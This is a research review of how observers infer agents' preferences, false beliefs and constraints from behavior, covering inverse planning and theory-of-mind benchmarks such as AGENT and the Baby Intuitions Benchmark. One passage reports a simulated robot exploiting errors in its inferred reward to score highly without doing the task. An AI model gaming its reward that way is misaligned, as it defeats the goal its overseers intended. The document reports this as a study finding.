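*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes an observer that infers an agent's preferences together with its false beliefs and its tendency to give in to temptation. The agents walk around a small grid of streets looking for lunch at places that include a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. One agent, Alice, takes the shortest route toward the cafe, passes a donut store just before reaching it, and eats donuts. Her route makes little sense for an agent that plans well. If she wanted donuts, the other branch was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking.

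Evans and colleagues explain walks like this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how impatient the agent is. Under this rule an agent can change its mind as it gets closer to a reward. As an invented example, suppose that k = 1, donuts are worth 6, the cafe is worth 10, and the cafe is two steps past the only donut store. Six steps before the store, donuts count for 6/7, or 0.86, and the cafe for 10/9, or 1.11, so Alice heads for the cafe. At the door of the store, donuts count for the full 6 and the cafe for only 3.3, so she goes in.

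Alice is a naive agent, because she does not foresee that she will change her mind. Beth, a sophisticated agent with the same preferences, does foresee it, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut store. Even if her detour takes ten steps, the cafe is still worth 0.91 to her when she sets out, more than the donuts.

An observer that knows about this kind of temptation can use Alice's lapse to narrow down how much she values the cafe. It must be worth more than 7.7 to her because she set out for it, and less than 18 because she gave in. An observer that assumes consistent planning can only treat her walk as a random mistake.

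The observer that Evans and colleagues built starts with many candidates for the agent it is watching. The candidates differ in their preferences, their beliefs about which places are open, their impatience, how reliably they choose, and whether they are consistent, naive or sophisticated. The observer treats them as equally likely within set ranges, then applies inverse planning to all of them at once.

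A single walk is often consistent with several explanations. Suppose the noodle shop is closed and an agent takes Beth's long route, which also leads past that shop. The agent may have been avoiding donuts, or it may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The walk is evidence of a taste for noodles only if the agent believed the shop was open.

Seeing more walks by the same agent helps the observer. In one test, the agent ate donuts twice and reached the cafe once, by the long route. The observer put the probability that the agent preferred the cafe at 0.59. A version of the observer that didn't account for temptation inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise.

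Evans and colleagues had no ground truth for these walks, so they used human judgment as their standard. They told 120 people that the agent knew which places were open, showed them earlier trips on which it had gone to the cafe, and asked them to rate several explanations. The highest-rated explanations were about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people saw a walk without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The observer ranked the same three explanations highest.

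The comparison on the three-walk test is weaker. Of 50 people, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe, which is close to the observer's 0.59 but also close to an even split. The result does suggest that people were not just counting meals, since most would then have answered donuts. But agreement with people cannot show that the observer is right about motives, particularly when the aim is to avoid a human bias. Evans and colleagues named finding a different standard as a priority for later work.

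### Paths the agent did not notice

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) did have a ground truth in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They studied agents that misunderstand their surroundings, using mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and several square blue blocks. Some blocks have a notch, a lighter square that the agent can walk through. Agents that overlook the notches treat each block as solid and walk around it. The observer can see the notches but does not know whether the agent noticed them.

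Each agent went through three mazes. In one of them it could reach the pink goal without using a notch, and in the other two it could not. The choices of goal therefore depend on both the preference and the oversight:

| Preferred goal | Noticed the notches? | Goal reached in the open maze | Goal reached in the other two mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | Yes | Pink | Pink |
| Pink | No | Pink | Yellow |
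| Yellow | Yes | Yellow | Yellow |
| Yellow | No | Yellow | Yellow |

The agent that prefers pink but overlooks the notches is the difficult case, because it goes to yellow two times out of three. Rane and colleagues compared two observers. A reward-only observer, which assumed that every agent understood the maze, confidently inferred that this agent preferred yellow. A joint observer, which inferred the preference and the oversight together, correctly inferred that it preferred pink. The two observers did about equally well in the other three cases.

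A simplified calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose an agent that can reach both goals picks its favorite with probability 0.9, all four kinds of agent are equally likely at the start, and the observer looks only at which goal the agent reached. For the reward-only observer, a pink-lover produces the sequence pink, yellow, yellow with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, and a yellow-lover with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, so the probability that the agent prefers pink is 0.10. The joint observer also considers agents that overlooked the notches and so had no choice in the last two mazes. Among these, a pink-lover produces the sequence with probability 0.9 and a yellow-lover with probability 0.1. Across all four kinds of agent, the probability that the agent prefers pink is 0.83.

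Without the open maze, the observer would have seen only the two mazes where pink lay behind notches, and the joint calculation would give pink a probability of 0.36. That is better than the reward-only answer of 0.01 but still below one half. To recover a goal that a constraint has hidden, the observer needs to see the agent at least once in a situation where the constraint does not matter.

Rane and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how much reward an observer can lose by ignoring the agent's mistaken picture of the world. The bound is proportional to the largest mismatch between that picture and reality, and to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound 110 times as large, so the observer can lose far more reward when the agent cares about the distant future.

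They then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each agent had realized it could walk through notches and which goal it preferred. In the difficult case, 70% inferred the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the others. Across the four cases, the average human answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint observer's answers and at 0.757 with the reward-only observer's.

Each of these correlations rests on only four points, and the observers disagree on only one of them. People also read in the instructions that an agent might not be paying attention to the notches, and that agents always choose their favorite goal if they think they can reach it. So people, like the joint observer, were given the constraint to look for, and 30% of people still got the difficult case wrong. The experiment shows that most people can use a possible constraint when someone points it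 out, but not whether they would have thought of it themselves.

### Agents that cannot search far enough

An agent may see every path and still lack the time or ability to work out where they all lead. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. When both are easy to find, it goes to the orange star. When the route to the orange star is just as short but harder to find, it goes to the blue one. The Boltzmann rule cannot explain the change because it depends only on what each option is worth, not on how hard that is to work out.

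Jacob and colleagues instead give each agent an inference budget, which is the number of steps its search can run before the agent has to act. The observer infers the budget along with the goal. Many search methods build each answer on the previous one, so a search that looks 20 moves ahead also produces the answers for 1 to 19 moves. The observer can therefore test all 20 budgets with little more computation than the longest one requires.

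The first test used simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each worth a different amount. Each agent had a budget that let it look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The observer knew how the agents searched and how they judged a position, but not their budgets or the value they placed on each exit. It inferred the budgets almost perfectly and correctly predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for an observer that used the Boltzmann rule.

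Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from the inferred values of the exits. If so, the observer inferred the agents' limits better than their goals, which is the opposite of what a system meant to infer motives needs. However, the agents chose partly at random, so no observer could have predicted every move. The test was easy in one respect, because the observer used the same model of the search that had generated the agents' behavior.

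People's budgets are unknown, so Jacob and colleagues checked whether the inferred ones made sense. In records of human chess games, the inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. They found a similar pattern in a game where a speaker describes one of three colors and a listener has to pick it out. Here the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning the speaker does about the listener. A speaker with no budget calls a purple patch "purple", while one who thinks about the listener may call it "blue" because another patch is more obviously purple. Speakers in the least successful pairs seemed purely literal, while those in more successful pairs seemed to mix literal descriptions with reasoning about the listener. In general, speakers reasoned about the listener only when the colors were hardest to tell apart.

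The budgets therefore seem to measure something real about people, but there is little evidence that they help an observer infer goals. Chess players all have the same known goal, so the chess test involved no hidden motive. Even there, inferring budgets for players at each skill level predicted 44.2% of moves correctly, only slightly more than the 43.8% for the best existing method. In the color game, the observer does have to infer a hidden goal, which is the color the speaker meant. Grouping players by skill and inferring a budget for each group gave 84.0% correct answers, against 83.9% with a Boltzmann model. Grouping the rounds by difficulty instead gave 82.7%, slightly worse than the 83.3% for an observer that took every description literally.

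### Learning how the agent plans

All of these observers start from a researcher's list of possible limits. If the agent's actual flaw is not on the list, joint inference cannot find it. Shah and colleagues tried to do without the list by having the observer learn from data how the agent plans. Their agents move around the kind of grid described earlier, with seven squares that carry rewards or penalties.

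Shah and colleagues represent the agent's planning with a neural network. The network takes a map of the grid and the reward on each square, and outputs the probability of each action on every square. Its structure imitates the repeated calculations in the Bellman equation, but its parameters are adjustable, so it can learn to plan badly in the same way as the agent. If the researchers know the rewards, they adjust the network until its actions match the agent's. If they already have a trained network, they hold it fixed and adjust the rewards until the actions match.

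The first method relies on agents with known goals. The observer learns how the agent plans from 7,000 grids whose rewards it knows. It then uses the trained network to infer the rewards on another 1,000 grids. This works only if the agent plans the same way on both sets of grids.

The second method uses no known goals and assumes that the agent is close to optimal. The observer first trains the network on simulated examples to imitate a perfect planner. It then uses that network to infer an initial set of rewards, and adjusts both together to fit the agent's behavior more closely.

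Shah and colleagues tested both methods on six kinds of agent. One planned perfectly, and the others were naive, sophisticated, myopic, overconfident or underconfident. The underconfident agent overestimates the risk of slipping, so it takes long detours around penalties it would probably never have hit. They also built a version of each agent that followed the Boltzmann rule and so made random errors too, for a total of twelve. The score is the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goal, as a percentage of the most it could have earned.

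One comparison used the same network trained on a fixed assumption, either that agents plan perfectly or that they follow the Boltzmann rule. Another used an exact calculation instead of the network and assumed nearly perfect planning. The table shows average scores.

| Observer | Six agents without random errors | Six agents with random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
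| Network, assumes the Boltzmann rule | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learns planning from known goals | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learns planning without known goals | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact calculation, assumes nearly perfect planning | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

On average, observers that learned how the agent plans did better than those that assumed it. The gains were largest for agents that were both impatient and error-prone. For the naive and sophisticated agents with random errors, the observer that learned from known goals scored 98.5 and 98.8, while the one that assumed the Boltzmann rule scored 77.3 and 74.5.

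The results for agents without random errors are less encouraging. Five of these six agents had a systematic bias, but learning about it from known goals gave the same average score as assuming they had none. The exact calculation did better than both, even though its assumption was wrong. With the overconfident agent, for example, it scored 97.5, compared with 82.1 for the observer that had learned the agent's planning from known goals. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's errors as a planner outweighed the benefit of its flexibility.

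The score, like regret, may also hide some differences between the observers. An agent can take a foolish route and still end up at its favorite square. An observer that identifies this square will earn nearly the full reward by going there and staying, even if it has misunderstood everything else. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is why assuming perfect planning worked so well.

They also ran the second method without first training the network to plan well, and the average score fell from 86.4 to 2.6. Yet this version was the best of all at predicting behavior. When they moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's actions, while the other observers that used the network managed between 60% and 64%. The exact calculation, which scored 98.1 on that agent's reward, predicted only 26% of its actions. (None of these figures could be very high,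 because several actions are often equally good.)

The failed version scored 2.6 on all twelve agents, which suggests that its network had learned to predict actions without using the rewards. A planner that ignores its reward is one of the absurd explanations that an observer cannot rule out from behavior alone, and ordinary training apparently produced one here. A tester who measured only predictions would have chosen this observer as the best.

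### What known goals buy, and what they assume

Schwarzer and colleagues reran this benchmark in the 2026 version of their paper with an observer that has no planner. Their network takes the agent's action probabilities on every square and the wall positions, and directly outputs a map of the rewards. They trained it on 5,000 grids with known rewards, used another 2,000 to choose the best version, tested it on 1,000 more, and repeated the procedure 30 times. For all twelve agents, it scored close to the maximum and matched or beat Shah and colleagues' method, which also learns from known goals. Schwarzer and colleagues think their observer does better because it avoids learning an imperfect planner and then reasoning backward through it.

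An observer that sees many agents walk away from goals it knows they have can learn to interpret the same behavior correctly in a new agent, which it could not learn from more behavior alone. Schwarzer and colleagues tested an extreme case with a simulated robot arm. The arm was supposed to reach a target, but in the demonstrations it circled the target's mirror image on the other side of the table. They scored each newly trained robot by the fraction of the initial distance to the target that it closed, averaged over time. A robot trained on the inferred goal scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for one trained on the true goal. Three standard methods that imitate the demonstrations all scored below zero, meaning the arm was farther from the target on average than when it started.

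The observer could also learn from gestures. In another task, the robot had to pick up an object and carry it to a target, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching toward the target. The robot scored 0.82 when trained on the inferred goal and 0.90 when trained on the true goal. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the inferred reward approaches the average reward an ideal observer would calculate. In principle, then, an observer can learn from examples instead of relying on an explicit theory of how agents go wrong.

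This takes a lot of data. With the circling demonstrations for the harder task of carrying an object, the robot scored 0.78 when the observer had trained on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labeled states each, but 0.02 when it had trained on 80 tasks with 100 labeled states each. The observer also misjudged situations that its labels did not cover, and the robot sometimes exploited these errors to collect high inferred reward without doing the task.

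Schwarzer and colleagues' method also depends on the strong assumption that behavior in training and in use comes from the same distribution, so it may fail on kinds of agent that were absent from training. In the grid benchmark, each test involves one kind of agent, so the observer never has to work out which flaw it is dealing with. The observer also outputs only a reward, so it can allow for an agent's limit without identifying it. This makes it hard to tell from the observer's answers whether it would still be right if the limit changed.

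Training also requires knowing the agents' goals, which is easy when the agents are simulated. For people, Schwarzer and colleagues suggest either assigning goals and recording how people pursue them, or having others label the goals of people they observe. Those labels could carry the labelers' attribution bias, which the observer would then learn. Assigning goals avoids this problem, but only works for tasks simple enough that a researcher can write the goal down.

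### When the goal is known and the constraint is not

In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the observer knows the agent's reward and has to infer which constraints it obeyed. For example, an engineer may know that drivers want to reach their destination quickly, but not the minimum distance they keep from the car ahead. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers usually assume the reward is known because different combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behavior.

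The observer starts by planning the best path with no constraints. If the agent took a different path, the observer assumes that some part of its own path that the agent never visited is forbidden, and plans again. It repeats this until its path matches the agent's. This is the choice-set calculation from the previous section in reverse. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, an agent that can choose between a path worth 10 and one worth 9 takes the worse path 27% of the time. The probability that it takes the worse path five times in a row is about 0.001. If the better path is forbidden, that probability is 1, so five such trips are strong evidence of a constraint.

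An observer that knows the reward still can't be sure of the constraints, because forbidding every square the agent never visited would also explain its behavior perfectly. To avoid this, most methods look for the smallest set of constraints that accounts for what the agent did. They forbid squares that a good path would have crossed and allow those the agent had no reason to visit. An observer that follows this rule will miss any real constraint that did not affect the agent's path.

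Testing these methods also requires simulated agents. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey. They therefore wrote constraints into simulated environments and trained expert agents to respect them. In one environment, a pendulum earns more reward on its left side but is not allowed to go too far left. The observer watches the experts, infers a constraint, and trains an imitator to obey it. The benchmark scores the imitator on how often it breaks the true constraint and how much reward it collects before doing so.

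A constraint and a dislike can produce the same behavior. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example with two paths, which we can picture as a commuter's routes home. The route through a park is worth 10 and the route around it is worth 9, but the commuter always goes around. The park may be closed to them, or they may dislike it, which an observer could represent as a penalty of 1.5 for entering. With that penalty, the route through the park is worth only 8.5, so the commuter would go around even if the park were open.

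Now suppose roadworks reduce the value of the longer route from 9 to 8. A commuter who merely dislikes the park will now walk through it, since that route is worth 8.5, but one who can't enter because the park is closed will still have to go around.

| Situation | Value of going around | If the park is closed | If the commuter dislikes the park (penalty of 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the roadworks | 9 | Goes around | Goes around |
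| During the roadworks | 8 | Goes around | Goes through the park |

An observer that watched only before the roadworks cannot tell whether the commuter avoids the park because it is closed or because the commuter dislikes it, however many trips the observer saw. It may mistake a closure for a dislike, which is the usual attribution bias, or mistake a dislike for a closure and overlook something the commuter cares about. A tester can separate the two explanations by making the detour steadily worse until the commuter enters the park or the detour is so bad that no plausible dislike could explain taking it.

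## Which theory-of-mind benchmarks vary the agent's constraints, and what do they measure?

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do from what they want and believe. Researchers score this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scenes or stories with questions and correct answers. A benchmark can show whether an observer allows for an agent's constraints only if it varies those constraints, for example by adding roadworks to a commuter's route.

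Most benchmarks vary only what the agent knows. *FANToM* (2023), a benchmark built on conversations, lists several that rely on stories about false beliefs. *AutoToM* (2025) reproduces one such story from the BigToM benchmark. Kavya, a florist, sees fresh roses in her shop and starts arranging them in a bouquet, unaware that a monkey has since nibbled the petals. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. An observer can answer by tracking what Kavya saw, without working out what she wants or what else she could have done.

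A smaller group of benchmarks changes what the agent can do, for example by putting a wall around its favorite object. These are more directly relevant to attribution bias, because the observer has to decide how much of the behavior comes from the goal and how much from the constraint.

### Lunch trucks behind a wall

Baker and colleagues developed an early task of this kind in papers from 2011 and 2017. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) describes the later version, in which a student looks for lunch at two food truck parking spots, one hidden behind a wall. The trucks that might be parked there sell Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food. The observer has to infer which food the student likes and what the student believes about the hidden spot.

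Suppose the student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the wall, finds the Lebanese truck and goes back to eat Korean food. The student would have stopped at the first truck if Korean food were the favorite and stayed at the second if Lebanese were, so the favorite must be Mexican, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. An observer that looked only at the meal would wrongly infer that the favorite was Korean.

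In the 2011 version, a truck could also be absent, according to *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025). That paper replaces the trucks with restaurants that may be closed and describes the scenes to language models in text.

Baker and colleagues' observer used inverse planning, and its inferences closely matched those of people who saw the same scenes. As with the donut walks in the previous section, agreement with people is a weak standard when people may share the bias. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) note in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* that these evaluations provided fewer than 100 examples, far too few to train an observer that has to learn how agents behave.

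### An observer trained on whole populations

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) solved the shortage of examples by generating many simulated agents. Their observer, ToMnet, is a neural network that starts with no theory of how agents plan. One part condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers representing the agent's character. Another part does the same for the current episode, and a third uses both to predict the agent's next move and the object it will eventually take.

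In the main experiment on goals, the agents moved around an 11-by-11 grid with randomly placed walls and four colored objects. Each agent had its own reward values for the objects, received a penalty of 0.01 for every step and planned perfectly. ToMnet received some of an agent's past behavior and had to predict what the same agent would do in a new grid.

Sometimes the walls left only one object within reach. In one grid, ToMnet had inferred from earlier behavior that the agent preferred the pink object, and it predicted that the agent would usually go there. When the agent started in a walled-off corner, ToMnet predicted the blue object instead, so it had learned that walls can override preferences. But here ToMnet was predicting behavior from a preference, and motive inference means working out the preference from behavior. A harder test would show an observer an agent taking the blue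 object in that corner and check whether the observer avoids concluding that the agent likes blue.

In another experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave a fifth of the agents a much higher penalty per step, 0.5, so these agents generally took whatever was nearest. When ToMnet's input showed an agent walking a long way to an orange object, the model predicted that the agent would seek out orange from anywhere in a new grid. When the input showed an agent taking the nearest object, which was green, the model predicted that the agent would again take something nearby. ToMnet had therefore learned to infer less about an agent's preferences when the agent chose a nearby object than when it chose a distant one.

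Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet on agents that could see only the 5-by-5 area around them. Objects occasionally swapped places, and when this happened out of an agent's sight, the agent headed for the old location. ToMnet learned to predict this, and so passed a grid version of the classic false-belief test, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away.

Gandhi and colleagues point out that ToMnet was trained and tested on scenes from the same distribution, so all of these results may depend on patterns that hold only in scenes of that kind. Two benchmarks published in 2021 were designed to check this.

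### AGENT and the obstacle behind the screen

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) contains 3,360 trials made from short 3D animations. In each trial, an agent shaped like a sphere, cone or cube moves toward an object past walls, ramps, platforms or gaps. The observer first watches one or more videos of the agent's behavior, then a test video with either an expected or a surprising ending. Shu and colleagues modeled the benchmark's four scenarios on experiments with infants.

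| Scenario | What the observer sees first | Expected ending | Surprising ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal preferences | The agent goes to one of two objects | It goes to the same object, even if the objects have moved | It goes to the other object |
| Action efficiency | The agent gets past an obstacle to reach an object | The obstacle changes or disappears, and the agent takes the best path | It repeats the old path, or passes through a wall |
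| Unobserved constraints | The agent takes a curved path, partly hidden by a screen | The screen falls and reveals an obstacle that justifies the curve | The screen reveals no obstacle, or one too slight to justify the curve |
| Cost-reward trade-offs | The agent overcomes a medium obstacle for one object but only an easy one for the other | With both objects present, it goes to the first | It goes to the second |

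The observer rates how surprising each ending is and scores a point when it rates the surprising ending higher than the expected one, so guessing earns 50%. To check the endings, Shu and colleagues had 300 people rate a quarter of the test trials. The average ratings put every pair in the right order, and individual raters got about 91% right.

The paper compares two observers, BIPaCK and ToMnet-G. BIPaCK combines inverse planning with a physics simulator. It assumes that the agent chooses the path with the greatest reward minus effort, and it uses the familiarization videos to infer the reward of each object and how much effort movement takes. The probability of an observed path is proportional to exp(−βD), where D is its distance from the path the simulator plans, so the test ending is surprising if it is far from the planned path. ToMnet-G extends ToMnet with a network that represents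 every object and obstacle in the scene.

Some versions of each observer were trained on every type of trial. Others were tested on a type left out of their training, or were trained on three scenarios and tested on the fourth. The table shows the percentage of pairs ordered correctly.

| Observer | Goal preferences | Action efficiency | Unobserved constraints | Cost-reward trade-offs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
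| One person | 95 | 91 | 92 | 87 | 91 |
| ToMnet-G, all types in training | 84 | 98 | 89 | 89 | 90 |
| ToMnet-G, tested on a new type | 75 | 66 | 69 | 48 | 65 |
| ToMnet-G, tested on a new scenario | 71 | 65 | 73 | 75 | 71 |
| BIPaCK, all types in training | 99 | 97 | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| BIPaCK, tested on a new type | 98 | 97 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| BIPaCK, tested on a new scenario | 98 | 95 | 87 | 92 | 94 |

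When trained on every trial type, ToMnet-G was about as accurate as a person. But on trials where the surprising ending shows the agent passing through a solid wall, it scored 100% if its training included that type and 5% if it did not. The 5% means that it nearly always rated the path through the wall as less surprising than one that did not pass through it. A tester who saw only the 100% score would have concluded that the network had learned that walls block agents.

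The cost-reward trials are the best test of motive inference in the set. During familiarization, the agent reaches each object once and gives up on each object once. An observer must infer the agent's preference from the fact that it overcame a harder obstacle for one object than for the other, because the number of successes is the same for both.

In some of the test videos, a harder obstacle stands in front of the less preferred object, so an observer can succeed by expecting the agent to take the easy option, without inferring its preference. When this scenario was new to ToMnet-G, it averaged 75%, but it scored 95% on those trials and 55% on trials where the two objects were equally easy to reach and the answer depended only on the inferred preference.

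In the trials with a screen, it falls before the observer gives its rating. For both observers, Shu and colleagues removed the screen from the scene and filled in the hidden part of the path with a smooth curve, so each observer only had to compare this path with the one it would have predicted. High scores show that an observer can judge whether an obstacle justifies a detour once it knows about the obstacle, but not that it would have suspected a hidden obstacle by itself or held back from inferring that the agent simply likes curved paths.

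BIPaCK generalized much better to new trials, but it had advantages that an observer of real people would lack. Its designers gave it a physics simulation and the assumption that agents weigh reward against effort. In the main results, both observers also received the exact position of everything in the scene.

### When barriers surround the favorite

Gandhi and colleagues' benchmark uses simpler scenes, with flat shapes moving around a grid. One of its tests closely resembles the closed restaurant. An agent consistently picks one object over another for eight trials, then goes to the other object in the test. In one version of the test, barriers surround the preferred object on all sides, while in the other, both objects are within reach. The observer should find only the second version surprising. Related research found that 16-month-olds expected someone to reach for a toy in an open container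 and not for an identical toy under a lid.

Three neural networks of different designs got 74% to 82% of these pairs right, but they scored only 26% to 48% on the benchmark's basic preference test, where guessing would score 50%. Two of them mostly predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, regardless of its earlier choices. The networks are therefore very unlikely to have succeeded on the blocked trials by inferring that the agent had to settle for its second choice. A network that has learned only that agents don't move through barriers could do fairly well on these trials without representing the agent's preferences.

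Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, reached 99.7% on the same pairs with an observer that uses inverse planning. The observer estimates how likely the agent is to choose each object. When barriers block an object, it removes that object and rescales the remaining probabilities. Suppose the observer starts by treating every possible preference between a blue object and a red one as equally likely. After the agent chooses blue eight times, the chance that it chooses blue next is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.9, and the chance of red is 0.1. If barriers then surround the blue object, the observer removes it, and the chance of red rises to 1.

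Because of the same step, a forced choice leaves the observer's estimate of the agent's preferences unchanged, as with the closed restaurant. But the programmers wrote the step themselves, including the assumption that the agent knows which objects are out of reach. The score of 99.7% shows that the rule works when the barrier is visible, but not that an observer can discover the rule or apply it to a barrier it can't see. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) notes that others have since tried the benchmark with networks of the kind used in language models.

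### Editing a belief to see whether the goal follows

An observer can predict an agent's behavior correctly without using the agent's constraint. One way to test whether it uses the constraint is to change the constraint inside the observer and see whether its answer changes as it should. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) introduces an observer that allows this test.

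The simulated agents walk around a map with 24 places in six categories, such as places to eat and places to attend class. Each agent has fixed preferences and a list of the places it believes are open. All the places are in fact open, so the constraint exists only in the agent's beliefs. On each trip, the agent picks a category, then a place in that category that it believes is open, and takes nearly the shortest path there. The researchers therefore know the preferences, beliefs and destination behind every trip.

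The observer is a neural network that trains on these known answers and afterwards receives only the trips. It estimates an agent's preferences from ten earlier trips. To estimate beliefs, it also uses five recent trips, because an agent that has stopped visiting a favorite place may believe it is closed. The last part of the network predicts the destination from the two estimates and the path so far. It has no other access to the earlier trips, so the researchers can overwrite either estimate and see the new prediction.

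Halfway through a trip, the observer named the right destination 36% of the time, compared with about 4% for a random guess. A Bayesian observer that knew how the agents choose their routes was right 35% of the time. By the end of the trip, the Bayesian observer was right 93% of the time and the first observer 56%.

When Doering and colleagues replaced an agent's estimated preferences with a preference for a single different category, the predicted probability that the agent would head to a destination in that category rose by 34 percentage points on average. A milder edit, based on the average preferences estimated for agents heading to that category, raised it by about 15 points.

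Editing the beliefs had a much smaller effect. When the researchers marked the agent's actual destination as closed and the other places in its category as open, the predicted probability of that destination fell by only 1.5 points for familiar agents and 2.4 points for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because agents in the simulator never set out for a place they believe is closed. Once the researchers accounted for multiple trips by the same agent, the effect remained clear only for new agents.

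The observer was also poor at inferring beliefs, correctly classifying only 76% of the places as believed open or believed closed. No agent believed that more than five of the 24 places were closed, so an observer that always answered "open" would have been right at least 79% of the time, although it would never have found a false belief, and this observer found some. Removing beliefs from the network changed its accuracy on destinations by less than one percentage point. Good predictions of destinations were therefore not evidence that the observer was using the constraint.

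In a stricter test, Doering and colleagues gave the simulated agent the same edited preferences or beliefs and let it choose a destination again. After edits to beliefs, the observer's first choice matched the agent's 6% to 9% of the time. After edits to preferences, it matched about 20% of the time in a version of the simulator with more false beliefs, but only 9% in the original. They conclude that beliefs have a real effect, but a weaker one than preferences. Beliefs matter more for attribution bias, because they are where the agent's constraint is represented.

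### Do these benchmarks mostly test reading?

In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that language models fail at theory-of-mind stories mainly because they lose track of events. Because several older benchmarks are close to saturated, including BigToM, where GPT-4o scores 82%, Yi and colleagues studied harder ones with PDDL-MIND, a system that divides the work between a language model and an ordinary program.

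The language model first translates the opening of the story into a formal list of people, places and objects, and then the events into actions such as "open" or "grab". The program checks whether each action is possible at that point. If it is, the program updates the state of the world, and if not, it ignores the action. The language model then answers the question using this verified record. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMToM-QA, which is about one person's actions in a household, and MuMa-ToM, which involves several people.

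| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | With translated actions | With the verified record | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | 61.4 | 77.4 | 88.3 | 82.5 |
| MuMa-ToM | 41.8 | 79.6 | 88.8 | 93.5 |

The improvement was largest on questions about goals, which matter most for motive inference. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o's score rose from 43.5% to 85.7% on these questions, but only from 85.3% to 91.0% on questions about beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. A tester who saw only the original scores might have attributed the errors to a faulty theory of motives, when they came from losing track of the story.

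However, the result doesn't show that understanding other minds contributes little, because the program's record includes which objects each person has seen and which remarks they have heard. Working that out is much of what a false-belief story is meant to test. It is also how an observer learns which options an agent knew about, so an observer that gets it wrong will make the choice-set errors described earlier.

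Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the remaining failures and attributed 27 to faulty reasoning from a correct record. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees chips inside and leaves them there. This suggests that she didn't want the chips, but GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for them, even though it had a complete record of her options.

Yi and colleagues did not test AGENT or the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, and their explanation fits AGENT poorly. ToMnet-G received the exact position of every object and obstacle, so it could not have misread the scene, but it still failed on new types of trial.

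### Is predicting an agent enough?

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks measure the wrong ability. They distinguish literal theory of mind, predicting what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, responding well to that agent. They measure functional theory of mind by regret relative to the best possible response to the agent. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between the two the "knowing-doing gap".

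The paper's main example is rock, paper, scissors against a partner that plays the same move for 100 rounds. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Regret is how many fewer points per round a player averages than it would with the best response, so random play has a regret of 1. The language model LLaMA-2 70B predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time but had a regret of 0.97, hardly better than random play. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been about 0.05. A newer model, LLaMA-3 70B, still had a regret of 0.24 when the researchers told it the partner's next move, while a simple learning program that started with no knowledge of the game had a regret of 0.08.

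A model can also play well while predicting its partners' moves poorly. A version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had a regret of 0.07 against these partners but predicted their moves correctly only 64% of the time. Its regret in the same game rose to 0.91 against a partner that reacted to its moves.

Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on the game would probably solve it, but note that companies rarely retrain a model for each user, so the model has to adapt during the conversation. They also accept that prediction is enough for some uses, such as giving a person information to act on. A motive-inference system that only reports what an agent wanted is one such use. If the system also acts on its inference, as the helper that books tomorrow's dinner does, the tester needs to measure regret from the system's own actions, not from what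 a rational helper would do with the stated inference.

The rock, paper, scissors experiment barely tests motive inference, because a partner that always plays rock has no hidden goal to discover and no constraint that could mislead the observer. Its next move is obvious after a few rounds. A more relevant version would give the partner a reason for playing rock, such as a rule that forbids its other moves for the first 50 rounds. An observer that understood the rule would play paper for those 50 rounds and then stop relying on paper.

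## Do language models allow for constraints when they read motives from behavior?

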